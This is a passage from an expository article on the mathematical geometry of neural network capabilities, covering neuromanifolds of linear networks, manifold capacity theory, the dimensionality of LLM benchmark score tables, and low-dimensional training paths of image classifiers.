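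If the argument does carry over to real training, it is awkward for anyone who wants abilities to correspond to manifolds. Learning would tend towards singularities, where the solution set isn't a manifold. (Researchers have reported non-manifold structure in the embeddings of real models too.)

### The functions that an architecture can compute

When a solution set is empty, training cannot help, so it is useful to know which functions an architecture can compute with any choice of weights. *Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (Marchetti, Shahverdi and colleagues, 2025) studies the set of these functions, called the *neuromanifold*. Each point in the neuromanifold is a function from inputs to outputs. If the outputs are probabilities, the neuromanifold limits where networks with that architecture can appear in prediction space.

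The two-weight network can compute f(x) = sx for any slope s, so its neuromanifold is a straight line with s as its only coordinate. The hyperbola w₁·w₂ = 1 in weight space corresponds to the point s = 1 on this line, and the pair of crossing axes corresponds to s = 0. Mathematicians call the set of all weights that produce a given function its *fibre*. The dimension of a neuromanifold equals the number of weights minus the dimension of a typical fibre, which is 2 − 1 = 1 here. The line is smooth at s = 0 even though the fibre there has a crossing, so a singularity in weight space doesn't imply one in function space.

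Wider linear networks, which have no activation functions, have more interesting neuromanifolds. Consider one with two inputs, one hidden neuron and two outputs. It multiplies its input by a two-by-two matrix, and since both outputs are fixed multiples of the hidden neuron's value, all its outputs lie on one line. The matrix therefore has *rank* at most one, where the rank is the number of independent directions in the output. A two-by-two matrix has rank at most one when the product of its diagonal entries equals the product of the other two. The space of two-by-two matrices has four dimensions, and this equation removes one, so the neuromanifold has three. Counting weights also gives three. The network has four weights, but multiplying the hidden neuron's incoming weights by any nonzero number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the matrix unchanged, which removes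 one dimension.

The matrix that copies both inputs to the outputs has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Its diagonal entries multiply to 1 and the other two multiply to 0, so this function isn't on the neuromanifold, and the network can't learn to copy two independent numbers, whatever data it is trained on. Marchetti and colleagues give the general rule for a network with *a* inputs, *b* outputs and a hidden layer of *k* neurons, where *k* is smaller than both *a* and *b*. The neuromanifold consists of all matrices of rank *k* or less and has dimension *k*(*a* + *b* − *k*). A network with three inputs, two hidden neurons and three outputs has twelve weights, but its neuromanifold has eight dimensions.

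Despite their name, these sets usually aren't manifolds. Those of linear networks have singularities at all matrices of rank below k, which are the functions that a network with a narrower hidden layer could compute. In the two-by-two case, the only such matrix is zero, which is the tip of a cone. Marchetti and colleagues report that singularities also correspond to smaller subnetworks in several nonlinear architectures, and suggest that this may bias training towards simpler functions.

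Such a bias could arise at a corner. If a network's possible functions lay along the two edges of a right-angled corner, a quarter of the plane would be closer to the corner than to any other point on the edges. Training that finds the nearest available function would end at the corner for every target in that quarter. Not every singularity has this effect. In the linear network, the closest matrix of rank one or less to any nonzero matrix, by ordinary distance, has rank exactly one, so minimizing that distance leads to the zero matrix only if the target is zero.

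The dimension of a neuromanifold also sets a minimum on how many examples are needed to learn a function. Marchetti and colleagues consider networks with polynomial activations and a single output, and a target function that the network can compute exactly. With fewer examples than the neuromanifold has dimensions, infinitely many of the network's functions fit. With exactly as many, typically only finitely many fit, and one more example typically singles out the target. Unlike Cooper's count of weights, many of which may be redundant, the neuromanifold's dimension includes only variations that change what the network computes.

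Even if a function is on the neuromanifold, training may not find it. If the two-weight network starts at w₁ = w₂ = 0 and the target slope is 1, changing either weight alone leaves their product, the slope, at zero, so the gradient of the loss is zero and gradient descent doesn't move. Any small random change to the weights frees this network, but Marchetti and colleagues cite work on other architectures in which training has a positive probability of reaching points where it stops short of the target. They say that describing these points is an open problem for attention networks, which include most language models. The exact results in this field mostly concern polynomial activations, which networks in practical use rarely have, although polynomials can approximate other activations arbitrarily closely over a limited range.

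### How many categories a layer can separate

In manifold capacity theory, as in neural population geometry, a "manifold" is the cloud of a layer's activations for one category of input. *Statistical Mechanics of Neural Processing of Object Manifolds* (Chung, 2017) defines separating manifolds as giving all the points in each cloud the same label.

The theory measures how easily a *linear readout* can do this. A linear readout multiplies each neuron's activation by a number, adds up the results and checks whether the total is positive. This divides activation space with a flat boundary through the origin. For single points, the answer comes from a 1965 theorem by Thomas Cover. Four points in a plane can be labelled positive or negative in sixteen ways, and if no two points are in line with the origin, a straight line through the origin can produce eight of these. In general, when there are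 twice as many points as neurons, a flat boundary can produce exactly half of all the labellings. As the numbers of points and neurons grow, nearly every labelling becomes possible below two points per neuron and almost none above, so a layer's *capacity* for points is two per neuron.

Extended sets are harder to separate, because the boundary must keep clear of every point in them. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2015), in *Linear Readout of Object Manifolds*, calculate by how much. Let R be half the length of a line segment divided by the distance of its midpoint from the origin. Their formula gives a capacity of 2 for R = 0, 1 for R = 1 and ⅔ for endless lines. For a ball with radius R (in the same units) and D dimensions, they derive an approximation:

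$$\alpha \approx \frac{1 + 1/R^2}{D}$$

where α is the number of categories per neuron. With R = 1 and D = 10 this gives 0.2, so 1,000 neurons could separate about 200 categories. Halving the radius to 0.5 raises the estimate to 0.5, or 500 categories.

The approximation requires a large D and an R well above 1/√D, which is about 0.32 for ten dimensions. At R = 1 it is close to the exact capacity of 2/(D + 1), or about 0.18. At R = 0.5 it is too high, since the full formula gives about 0.36. At R = 0.1 it fails completely, giving 10.1 when the maximum capacity for any set is 2, the capacity of a single point. Compact categories are easier to separate than spread-out ones, as the simple formula suggests, but the formula exaggerates the gain for small categories.

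*Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds* (Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky, 2017) extends the theory to arbitrary shapes, because real categories aren't balls. It gives each shape an effective radius and an effective dimension, D, based on the points of the set that determine where the best boundary runs. Only the convex hull matters, which is the set together with everything that lies between its points. The theory therefore applies even to a finite cloud of activations, which isn't a manifold in the mathematical sense. D is also different from the intrinsic dimension. A tightly coiled wire has an intrinsic dimension of one, but its convex hull is close to a solid cylinder, so all three dimensions affect where a flat boundary can go.

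The calculations assume that the sets have random orientations, that each category gets one of two labels at random, and that the numbers of neurons and categories are very large. Capacity is therefore an average over all ways of dividing the categories into two groups, including pointless groupings such as dogs and lorries against cats and ships. A layer with low capacity might still separate the two groups that its users need to tell apart.

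Chou, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, applied a version of the theory that allows for correlations between categories. In one experiment, they trained a VGG-11 image classifier on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and varied how much training changed the network's features. At the "lazy" end of this range, the features barely change and the network mostly learns to read out what is already there, while at the "rich" end, training reshapes the features to suit the task. They then kept the trained features fixed, fitted a linear readout to pictures from CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and tested it on new CIFAR-100 pictures.

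Richer training kept improving the network's accuracy on CIFAR-10, its own task, and on distorted CIFAR-10 images. Accuracy on CIFAR-100, a related task, improved at first but dropped sharply once the training became very rich. The capacity for the CIFAR-100 classes fell along with it. Each class had a larger effective radius, and the directions in which it varied had become more closely aligned with the centres of other classes.

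The theory is useful here because accuracy on the original task didn't reveal the loss, while the geometry of the new classes shows what form it took. But the result doesn't establish a general cause. When the team repeated the experiment with ResNet-18, another image classifier, the fall in capacity came with a higher effective dimension instead. The measurements also cover only what a linear readout can recover, and a more elaborate readout, or further training of the whole network, might have done better on CIFAR-100. Chou and colleagues leave transformers, the usual design for language models, to future work, though other researchers have measured capacity in language models during reasoning.

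### From a given task to a model's capabilities

All three theories require a researcher to specify the task first, by supplying the examples and the loss, the target function, or the categories. But a language model is trained mainly to predict the next token, and people discover afterwards that it can also do arithmetic or translate. A set of arithmetic problems and a pass mark define a region of weight space, which contains the weight settings that pass. Whether training on text leads into that region depends on how it overlaps with the region of weights that predict text well, and on the path that training takes. None of the theories provides a way to calculate the overlap or the path for a network with billions of weights, so they can't be used to predict which capabilities a real language model will have.

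## Benchmark scores: how many dimensions separate one model from another

Researchers can also study what real models can do by testing many of them and looking for patterns in the results. This needs no theory of training, and public leaderboards list scores for thousands of models. The main question is how many numbers are needed to describe the differences between models. Published answers range from about one to more than thirty, depending largely on which models researchers include and whether they analyse whole benchmarks or single questions.

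### From a table to a cloud of points

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed a leaderboard from the company Artificial Analysis as of 6 July 2026. Each row of the table is a model at a particular reasoning setting, and each column is a benchmark. The study used twelve benchmarks, ranging from science questions to simulated professional work. Only 96 rows had scores on all twelve, so the data form a cloud of 96 points in a twelve-dimensional space. Zhu rescaled every column to the same variance so that benchmarks with a wide scale would not dominate the distances between points.

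All the benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and call it a "positive manifold", but it isn't a manifold in the geometric sense. The cloud is shaped roughly like a cigar that points towards higher scores on every benchmark. Its long axis, the leading principal component, has an eigenvalue of 9.53 out of a total of 12, or 79.4 per cent of the variance, which gives a participation ratio of about 1.6.

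Psychologists use the term *general factor* for the shared ability that such an axis seems to represent. They usually look for it with factor analysis, which resembles PCA but is designed to separate the variance that tests share from the variance peculiar to each test. With either method, the analyst must choose how many directions to keep. A strict rule called parallel analysis keeps a direction only if its eigenvalue is larger than random tables of the same shape would usually produce. In Zhu's data, the leading eigenvalue was far above the random level of 1.79. The next was only 0.91, well below its random level of 1.57, so the rule keeps only the first direction.

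Early studies found different numbers of factors, partly because they used different rules for counting them. In 2023, researchers compared 29 language models on 27 cognitive tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Zhu recounts that Ilić and Gignac (2024) found a general factor across 591 models and twelve tests, and that Maimon and colleagues (2026) used a looser rule and found eight factors in the scores of 60 models on 44 benchmarks. These results don't necessarily conflict, because a strong general factor can exist alongside several weaker ones.

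An ordinary scaling law predicts a model's performance from its size, or from the data and computing power used to train it. In 2024, *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* instead used a few principal components of the benchmark scores to predict how models would do on other tasks, including tasks in which the model acts as an agent. Such predictions can work even if the components don't correspond to anything inside the models.

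### The general factor and the Claude component

Epoch AI's 2025 analysis covers many more benchmarks than Zhu's, but most models have scores on only some of them, so the analysis estimates each missing score from similar models. The leading component accounts for about half the variance, and its largest weights are all positive and similar in size. A model's position along this component is therefore close to an average of its scores.

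The next component is only borderline distinguishable from noise. Models score high on it if they do well at operating a computer or carrying out office tasks, and badly at understanding video and at very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five lowest-scoring were all from OpenAI, which is why Epoch AI's article has "Claudiness" in its title.

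Epoch AI offers two explanations for the leading component. In the "deep" world, a single ability drives performance on all the benchmarks, and in the "contingent" world, developers improve each ability separately. AlphaGo, which could only play Go, is a precedent for the contingent world. Large language models are a precedent for the deep world, because they overtook specialized systems on many language tasks after training mainly to predict web text. Anthropic's work on agentic coding did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics, so the Claude component slightly favours the contingent world, though Epoch AI doesn't treat this as strong evidence.

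One possible test is to find an unusual benchmark that no developer has trained for and check whether its scores follow the leading component. They should in the deep world but not in the contingent one. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell which benchmarks are unusual for a model. Benchmarks that the best models do badly on also tend to attract more attention, which would bias any collection of unusual tests. Developers spend heavily on specialized training data, which might be better evidence for the contingent world, but they could be spending that money even if the training generalizes well.

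Some of the smaller components may not represent separate abilities at all. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the formula behind Epoch AI's index:

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here C is the capability of model m, D is the difficulty of benchmark b, and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. For example, suppose an easy benchmark has difficulty 0 and a hard one has difficulty 4, both with a slope of 1. As capability goes from 0 to 2, the easy score rises from 50 to 88 per cent and the hard score only from 2 to 12. As capability goes from 4 to 6, the easy score rises only from 98 to almost 100 per cent, while the hard score rises from 50 to 88. If the two scores are plotted against each other, with the easy score on the horizontal axis, the models lie on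 a curve that runs along that axis and then turns upward. PCA would find two components in these scores, although capability alone determines both scores.

Applying the logit, the inverse of σ, to each score straightens this curve. When Zhu did this with the leaderboard data, the leading factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 91.8 per cent, as one would expect if part of the extra structure were curvature. But curvature can't easily explain the differences between companies. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than the formula predicts on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and worse on GeoBench, which tests models on images. Google DeepMind's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

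### Release date and model size

If developers make steady progress on coding and medical knowledge through entirely separate efforts, a model from 2026 will still beat one from 2024 at both, so the two abilities will be correlated in any table that mixes the years. Zhu found that release date accounts for about half the variation in the leading factor. When Zhu subtracted the part of each benchmark score that release date predicts, the leading factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5 to 59.6 per cent, but the estimate was so uncertain that the share may not have fallen at all.

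Parallel analysis still kept one factor after this adjustment, so release date probably doesn't explain the whole pattern. This doesn't prove the deep world, because richer developers may have done more of every kind of separate work than poorer ones by any given date. The adjustment can also remove too much, since newer models really are better and some of what Zhu subtracted may have been a real general ability.

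Zhu also tested whether the smaller factors help with prediction, by hiding the four benchmarks that simulate professional or agentic work one at a time and predicting each one's scores from the other eleven. The plain average of the eleven accounted for 77 per cent of the variance in the hidden scores, and three factors accounted for 81 per cent. The improvement was small but statistically clear with linear methods, which predicted best. With methods based on decision trees, the average did better than the factors. Parallel analysis had rejected all but one factor, so a factor can fail a strict significance test and still help with prediction.

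Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, raises a similar problem about model size. When standard factor analysis was applied to results from a leaderboard of openly available models, the dominant factor seemed to reflect mostly the number of weights. Kearns argues that the leading component in observational scaling laws does too. The thesis proposes a "structured capabilities model", in which size affects several capabilities, the capabilities affect the scores, and every score also contains measurement error. When size is modeled separately from capabilities in this way, the dominant factor disappears. The model fits the data better than factor analysis on measures that penalize complexity, and it predicts results on unfamiliar tasks better than observational scaling laws do.

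General ability could still be real. If larger networks are better at almost everything because they are larger, size is a cause of the general factor rather than a rival explanation for it. Size also leaves much of the pattern unexplained. According to Zhu's summary of the thesis, removing the predicted effect of size lowered the average correlation between tasks only from 0.64 to 0.48. The method is also hard to apply to the leading commercial models, because developers rarely publish how many weights these models have.

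Size may also help explain why a single number can predict results on tasks unlike ordinary benchmarks. In *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, Spangher, Ho and colleagues (2026) had one model label texts according to a concept, such as whether a joke ends with a surprise, and had another try to work out the rule from the labels. They gave each of 14 models one capability score, based on 240 simple checks, and for each of 1,270 concepts fitted a curve relating that score to the results. When they refitted the curves without the most capable model, the median error in predicting its results was 9 per cent. The models ranged from 1.2 billion to 73 billion weights, so the capability score may partly reflect size.

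### Why the strongest models look more varied

The number of dimensions also depends on how wide a range of ability the table covers. *The Evaluation Blind Spot*, by the independent researcher Jason Z. Wang, compares whole leaderboards with the half of the models that have the highest average scores:

| Data | Benchmarks | Models | Participation ratio, all models | Participation ratio, top half |
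|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open LLM Leaderboard v2 | 6 | 458 | 1.88 | 2.86 |
| Open LLM Leaderboard v1 and v2 | 12 | 295 | 2.11 | 4.80 |
| LiveBench | 7 | 37 | 2.63 | 4.74 |
| Epoch AI's data | 31 | 49 | 7.12 | 5.71 |

Selecting models by score can by itself make the strong models seem to differ in more ways than models in general, as they seem to in the top three rows. Suppose six benchmarks all correlate at 0.66 with one another. The leading eigenvalue is then 4.3, the other five are 0.34 each, and the participation ratio is 1.9. The leading component is the average score, so keeping only the top half of models by average score reduces the variance along that component. If the scores are normally distributed, this variance falls to 36 per cent of its former value, from 4.3 to about 1.6, while the variance in the other directions stays the same. The participation ratio therefore rises from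 1.9 to 3.5.

Statisticians call this *restriction of range*. For six benchmarks, it predicts a larger rise than Wang found. The same calculation for twelve benchmarks, starting from a ratio of 2.11, gives about 4.5, close to the reported 4.80. In this example the bottom half of the models would show the same rise, so Wang's figures are not evidence that models specialize as they get stronger.

The effect still matters to anyone choosing between strong models, because when their averages are similar, the smaller differences decide which one ranks first. Wang made 500 random splits of the twelve benchmarks into two groups of six, and in 92 per cent of the splits, different models ranked first in the two groups.

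In Epoch AI's data, the participation ratio instead falls from 7.12 to 5.71. All 49 models in that table were already frontier models, so their range was restricted from the start. Small samples also lower the participation ratio. Halving the number of models would by itself lower it from 7.12 to about 6.2, according to an approximate rule that Chun and colleagues derived for activations.

Sha and Zhao (2026), in *BenchScope*, calculated a participation ratio of 1.66 across all 4,576 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They then ranked the models by average score and recalculated the ratio in overlapping windows of 500. Restricting the range of scores in this way should raise the ratio above 1.66 in every window. It rose to 2.65 for the weakest models and 2.52 for the strongest, but fell to 1.40 in the upper middle of the ranking. Sha and Zhao think that scores become more positively correlated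 as models improve, until different approaches to training make the best models diverge.

Their explanation of the drop is doubtful. If all the models in a window have nearly the same average, a model that is better on one benchmark has to be worse on another, so the scores can't all be positively correlated. A ratio of 1.40 is more likely to come from one dominant trade-off. This may be between following instructions and everything else, since instruction following is the benchmark least correlated with the rest.

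### Single questions instead of averages

A benchmark score is an average over many questions, and averaging hides much of the variation between models. For MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in fourteen subjects, Sha and Zhao calculated a participation ratio of 1.1 from the average score in each subject, but 6.8 from the right and wrong answers to its 12,257 individual questions. One version of BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks, had a ratio of 29.

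Most of those 29 dimensions are probably noise. Only about eight components were larger than shuffled data would produce, and only two or three were reasonably consistent when Sha and Zhao split the models into random halves. Noise inflates the count because chance plays a large part in any single answer. Suppose 1,000 questions all depend on one general ability, but chance affects the answers so much that any two questions correlate at only 0.1. With enough models, the participation ratio for the questions would be about 91. If the same questions were grouped into ten benchmarks of 100 each, chance would mostly average out, any two benchmarks would correlate at about 0.92, and the ratio would be 1.2, even though the number of real abilities is one in both cases.

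*JE-IRT* (Yao, Jarvis and colleagues, 2025) also works with individual questions, but allows for specialization from the start. Item response theory, the usual approach in educational testing, gives each test-taker one ability score. JE-IRT instead represents every model and every question as a vector, an arrow with a direction and a length. The direction of a question's arrow represents its topic, and the length its difficulty. To predict whether a model will answer correctly, the method measures how far the model's arrow extends in the question's direction and subtracts the question's length. Suppose a model's arrow extends 3 units towards law and 1 unit towards arithmetic. On questions of length 1, it has an 88 per cent chance of being right in law and a 50 per cent chance in arithmetic. Another model could have the opposite profile, so neither would be better overall.

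The team fitted the usual one-ability method to 112 models' answers to 3,000 questions, and it worked badly. It predicted that the models would almost all agree on 42.5 per cent of the questions, but they were unanimous on only 2.7 per cent. On two mathematics benchmarks, stronger models often missed questions that weaker ones answered correctly. By itself, this is weak evidence against a single ability. If a strong model has an 80 per cent chance on every question and a weak one has a 60 per cent chance, the strong model will miss a fifth of the questions that the weak one gets right, just by luck. The questions that stronger models were less likely than weaker ones to answer correctly are better evidence, though wrong answer keys could account for some of them.

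Predictions were most accurate with vectors of about 256 dimensions. The 112 models can differ from one another along at most 111 independent dimensions, so many of the 256 presumably help to tell questions apart. Sixteen dimensions were enough to beat an earlier method that used 252, and Yao and colleagues call the useful structure effectively low-dimensional. Their results are therefore compatible with a strong general factor in leaderboard averages. A few numbers may be enough to predict a model's benchmark average very well, even though predicting its answer to a single question requires knowing what the question is about.

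Quantitative ability stands out in question-level data. JE-IRT has an arithmetic direction that picks out questions requiring calculation, even in subjects such as virology. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) gives each school or college subject its own ability direction. Most of these lie close to a general direction, and those for mathematics and physics depart from it most clearly. The leading component of the subject directions, which explains 37.6 per cent of their variation, mainly reflects this difference.

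### Attainable scores and training compute

A developer with a fixed budget may want to know how high a model could score. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated this in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, using about 5,000 existing and 2,000 newly tested models. They plotted each model's benchmark score against the amount of computation used in *pretraining*, the initial training on large amounts of text. Most of the models had also received *post-training*, later training to follow instructions or reason better.

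The team fitted an S-shaped curve near the top of the points, so that about 2 per cent of models with any given amount of computation score above it. They didn't use the single best score, because a few outliers would then determine the curve. The curve has the form

$$q(z) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + \beta z)$$

where z is the logarithm of the computation, y₀ is the floor, L is the height of the S, and a and β set its position and steepness. The fitting procedure penalizes a curve that passes below a model's score 49 times as heavily as one that passes the same distance above it. That moves the curve upwards until only about one model in fifty is left over it.

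A model pretrained with 10²⁴ arithmetic operations could reach an estimated 83 per cent on IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions, 54 per cent on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, and 42 per cent on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. To test whether the curves were stable over time, Zhang and colleagues fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next, covering mid-2022 to March 2025. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of new models above the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 2 per cent. On MATH, newer models kept scoring higher for the same amount of computation, so the curve kept rising. The IFEval curve also shifted, but less.

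The curves were useful but not much better than a simpler rule, a single ceiling that ignores computation. Their average calibration error on later models was 2.2 percentage points, against 3.6 for the single ceiling. They also describe only the training methods that developers had tried, so a better method would raise the attainable score without more computation.

The gap between pretrained and post-trained models depends on the task. Models with only pretraining scored close to the curve on MMLU-Pro but well below it on MATH and IFEval. A model's score before post-training can therefore badly understate its capability, if capability includes what post-training could bring out.

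The six curves set a separate ceiling for each benchmark, so for any budget they mark out a box in score space. They don't give the frontier, because there may be no single model that reaches all six ceilings at once. Sha and Zhao found that the overall leader among 4,576 models ranked only 441st on MATH, so the frontier may fall well short of the box's corner.

### The jagged frontier

People often say that AI has a "jagged frontier", meaning that a model can succeed at one task and fail at another that seems no harder. Geometrically, all possible tasks are points on a plane, with similar tasks close together, and the height of a surface above each point shows how well the model does that task. A jagged surface has peaks next to deep holes. How jagged it looks depends on the arrangement of the tasks, which people usually base on human ideas of similarity and difficulty. The same results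 might look much smoother if the tasks were arranged by how similar they are for language models.

A jagged frontier is compatible with the finding that one component dominates benchmark scores. Suppose every model is good at history and bad at counting letters, and that better models are better at both. Every model then has a jagged profile, but the models differ along only one dimension because they all have the same profile, shifted up or down. PCA on a normal table of scores can't detect this shared unevenness because it starts by subtracting each benchmark's average.

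Standardizing each model's scores, instead of each benchmark's, would reveal the pattern of high and low scores that the models share. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) seems to do this for ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks, since it standardizes the columns of a 23-by-ten matrix. If the columns are the models, the leading component, with 95.25 per cent of the variance, shows that the ten models score high on the same tasks and low on the same tasks. It would not show whether some models are better than others at cybersecurity overall.

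The smaller components do show strengths and weaknesses that models don't share, such as Claude's strength in agentic tasks. Score space therefore shows how one model's strengths differ from another's better than it shows the strengths and weaknesses they all share.

### One model, several positions

All of these analyses treat a model as one point, but the same model can get very different scores depending on the *harness*, the software that gives it the task, manages its memory and carries out its actions. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of a set of interactive puzzles with a basic harness, and 90 per cent with one that manages its context (the information available to it at each step) better. The two results are 30 points apart on one axis, and two different models could easily be closer than that.

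Both scores would be correct. The lower one is fairer for comparing the model with others that also ran in the basic harness. The higher one is better evidence of what the model can do when suitably equipped. A model is therefore better represented by a set of points, one for each combination of harness, prompt and reasoning setting. Its default behaviour is one of these points, and its capability depends on which setups count as acceptable help.

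How researchers handle a model's scores from different reasoning settings can change the number of dimensions they find. Epoch AI keeps each model's highest score, whereas Zhu's main analysis treats every setting as a separate row. When Zhu kept only one row per model, the leading factor's share of the common variance rose from 74.5 to 90.2 per cent.

Even when every model is tested with the same harness (the software around the model), that harness may suit some models better than others. According to Ho and colleagues, Epoch AI's benchmark collection combines in-house tests, which use consistent setups, with outside results that generally don't use the same harness for different models. Some of the apparent difference between Claude and its competitors could therefore come from the harnesses.

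## Controlled training runs: the paths networks take as they learn

Leaderboards cover finished models, and outsiders rarely know how companies trained them. Researchers who train networks themselves can change one factor at a time and save copies of each network during training. The saved copies of one network form a path in prediction space. Comparing many paths shows how much they depend on the network's design, training method and task. Other experiments follow learning in activation space, or in a "concept space" whose axes are properties such as colour and size.

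### From ignorance to truth

Mao and colleagues collected their 151,407 snapshots by training 2,296 networks to classify the pictures in CIFAR-10. The networks had between 0.3 million and 43.9 million weights and used six architectures. Four were convolutional networks, which apply the same small filters all over a picture. One was fully connected, and one was a vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches and compares them. The runs also differed in their random initial weights, the optimizer (the rule that turns errors into weight changes), the number of pictures per update, and whether the team penalized large weights or randomly cropped and flipped the pictures. The team had planned 3,120 runs but left out those that failed because of numerical errors, so the collection has fewer vision transformers and large networks than intended.

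Two landmarks help to describe the paths. A model at *ignorance* gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 on every picture, which is roughly where most networks start. A model at *truth* gives the correct class a probability of 1 every time. The team measured how far apart two models P and Q are with the Bhattacharyya distance:

$$d(P,Q) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\ln\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sqrt{p_n(c)\,q_n(c)}$$

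Here p and q are the probabilities that the two models give to class c for picture n. The inner sum measures the overlap between their predictions for one picture, from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical predictions. The overlap between ignorance and truth is √0.1, or about 0.32, on every picture, so the distance between them is about 1.15. A model's distance from truth is half its cross-entropy loss, the quantity that training is designed to reduce.

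The logarithm keeps the distance useful when there are many pictures. Some other distances multiply the overlaps together. If one pair of models has an overlap of 0.999 on every picture and another pair has 0.99, the products over 50,000 pictures are about 10⁻²² and 10⁻²¹⁸. Both are practically zero, so under a distance based on them, the models in each pair would appear completely different. The Bhattacharyya distances are 0.001 and 0.01.

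Networks also learn at different speeds, so two networks could follow the same path and still seem far apart after 1,000 updates. The team therefore found the nearest point to each snapshot on the geodesic from ignorance to truth, and called its position, from 0 to 1, the snapshot's *progress*. This let them compare paths at equal progress. The geodesic describes an unrealistic way of learning, in which the model improves equally on all pictures. Halfway along, it would give the correct class a probability of about 0.66 for every picture. All the real paths bend away from the geodesic, probably because networks learn easy pictures early and confusing ones late.

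To draw a map, the team used a variant of PCA that starts from a table of distances between snapshots. Under the Bhattacharyya distance, two models can be farther apart than the sum of their distances to a third. For example, two models that are certain of opposite answers are infinitely far apart, but a model that gives each answer a probability of 0.5 is only 0.35 from both. As a result, some eigenvalues are negative, and separation along those axes reduces the distance between two points instead of adding to it. The second axis of the CIFAR-10 map is one of these, so snapshots that look far apart on the map can actually be close together.

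The map preserved 76 per cent of the structure with three axes and 98 per cent with fifty. In a smaller experiment on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes, the figures were 84 and 96 per cent. The share preserved is one minus the square root of a fraction, which is the sum of the squared eigenvalues for the axes left out divided by the sum for all the axes.

### How few dimensions a random walk needs

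Those percentages are less impressive than they look, because aimless motion can do even better. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, studied a point that takes many random steps in a space with far more dimensions than steps. Nearly every step is at right angles to all the others, so by a strict count the walk needs a new dimension for each step. But as the walk gets longer, the share of the variance along the k-th principal component approaches

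$$\rho_k = \frac{6}{\pi^2 k^2}$$

This happens because random steps accumulate. You can break the walk's movement over time into waves, and the largest by far is the slowest, which takes the whole walk to complete half a cycle. A wave with k half-cycles has 1/k² of the slowest wave's variance. The first three components hold 61, 15 and 7 per cent of the total variance, or 83 per cent altogether, and the participation ratio is exactly 2.5. Mao and colleagues' measure squares the eigenvalues, which gives more weight to the large ones, so three components would score about 92 per cent on it. That figure is only roughly comparable with their 76 per cent, because their distances aren't straight-line distances.

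Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein found that a random walk also produces smooth curves when its leading principal components are plotted against each other. The first two components form a simple arc. They then recorded the weights of ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights, as it trained on ImageNet. Its path through weight space looked much like a random walk with a steady drift added. A single training run that seems to follow a smooth curve in two or three dimensions is therefore very weak evidence of structure.

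The random-walk baseline is much lower for many runs than for one. If 2,296 independent random walks start from the same point, each moves in its own directions, so three components can hold only about 0.1 per cent of the combined variance. Mao and colleagues found a similar effect in weight space. When they pooled runs of the same network from different initial weights, the share of variance in the leading components fell in proportion to the number of initializations. In prediction space, however, the same three axes worked well for all the runs together. These shared axes are much stronger evidence than the small number of dimensions.

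### Separate runs on nearly the same path

Architecture affected the paths most. When the team grouped the paths by how close they were at equal progress, the convolutional networks formed one cluster, and the fully connected networks and vision transformers formed another. Within each cluster, the paths were about 0.1 apart on average. The choice of optimizer had the second-largest effect. The optimizer's exact settings, the penalty on large weights, and the cropping and flipping of pictures hardly mattered. Runs that differed only in their initial weights were typically within 0.05 of their average, compared with a distance of 1.15 between ignorance and truth.

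A network's size mostly affected how fast it learned. The largest network, with 43.9 million weights, followed much the same path as a network of similar design with 0.3 million, but got further along it with the same number of updates. A small network may therefore show roughly what a larger one will learn next, at least for this task.

Part of the agreement is unavoidable, since nearly all the networks started near ignorance. Most also learned to fit the training pictures almost perfectly, so their paths had to end near truth. The team found they could build a very similar map from only four points: ignorance, truth, and two averages of snapshots, one from early in training and one from late. Four points span three dimensions, so the three axes seem to reflect where the networks start, where they finish, and which pictures they learn early and late.

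One experiment removed the common starting point. The team first trained networks on CIFAR-10 pictures with random labels, which took them to distant corners of prediction space, and then switched to the correct labels. The direct route from such a corner to truth stays at least 0.83 away from ignorance. The networks instead went back towards ignorance, some to within 0.1 of it, and joined the usual path, typically within three passes through the data. After this detour, they made more errors on new pictures than networks that had started normally.

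Predictions on new pictures are also better evidence because nothing forces the networks to agree on them. The median error ranged from 9.6 per cent for the large convolutional network to 39.7 per cent for the fully connected one, so the paths no longer ended at the same point. Even so, three axes preserved 63 per cent of the structure. The architectures differed more clearly than on the training pictures, but networks with the same architecture made much the same mistakes. Training on the same labels can't explain this by itself, because networks with perfect training scores could still make many different patterns of mistakes on new pictures.

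The set of paths is a manifold only in a loose sense. About 1,500 snapshots, from 370 runs, had the same error rate as ignorance but were far from it because their probabilities were uneven. More than half of those networks later learned to fit every training picture. In another experiment, on artificial data, the team compared 200 networks at the same early stage of training. This slice through the paths wasn't low-dimensional, although the complete paths were. The paths seem to resemble a frayed rope, which looks like a curve from far away but has no simple shape in cross-section.

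### Why the paths coincide

All these networks learned from the same pictures with the same correct labels, so the common path could reflect the data more than the networks themselves. The experiment with random labels supports this suspicion, because its paths were also low-dimensional even though there was no rule to learn.

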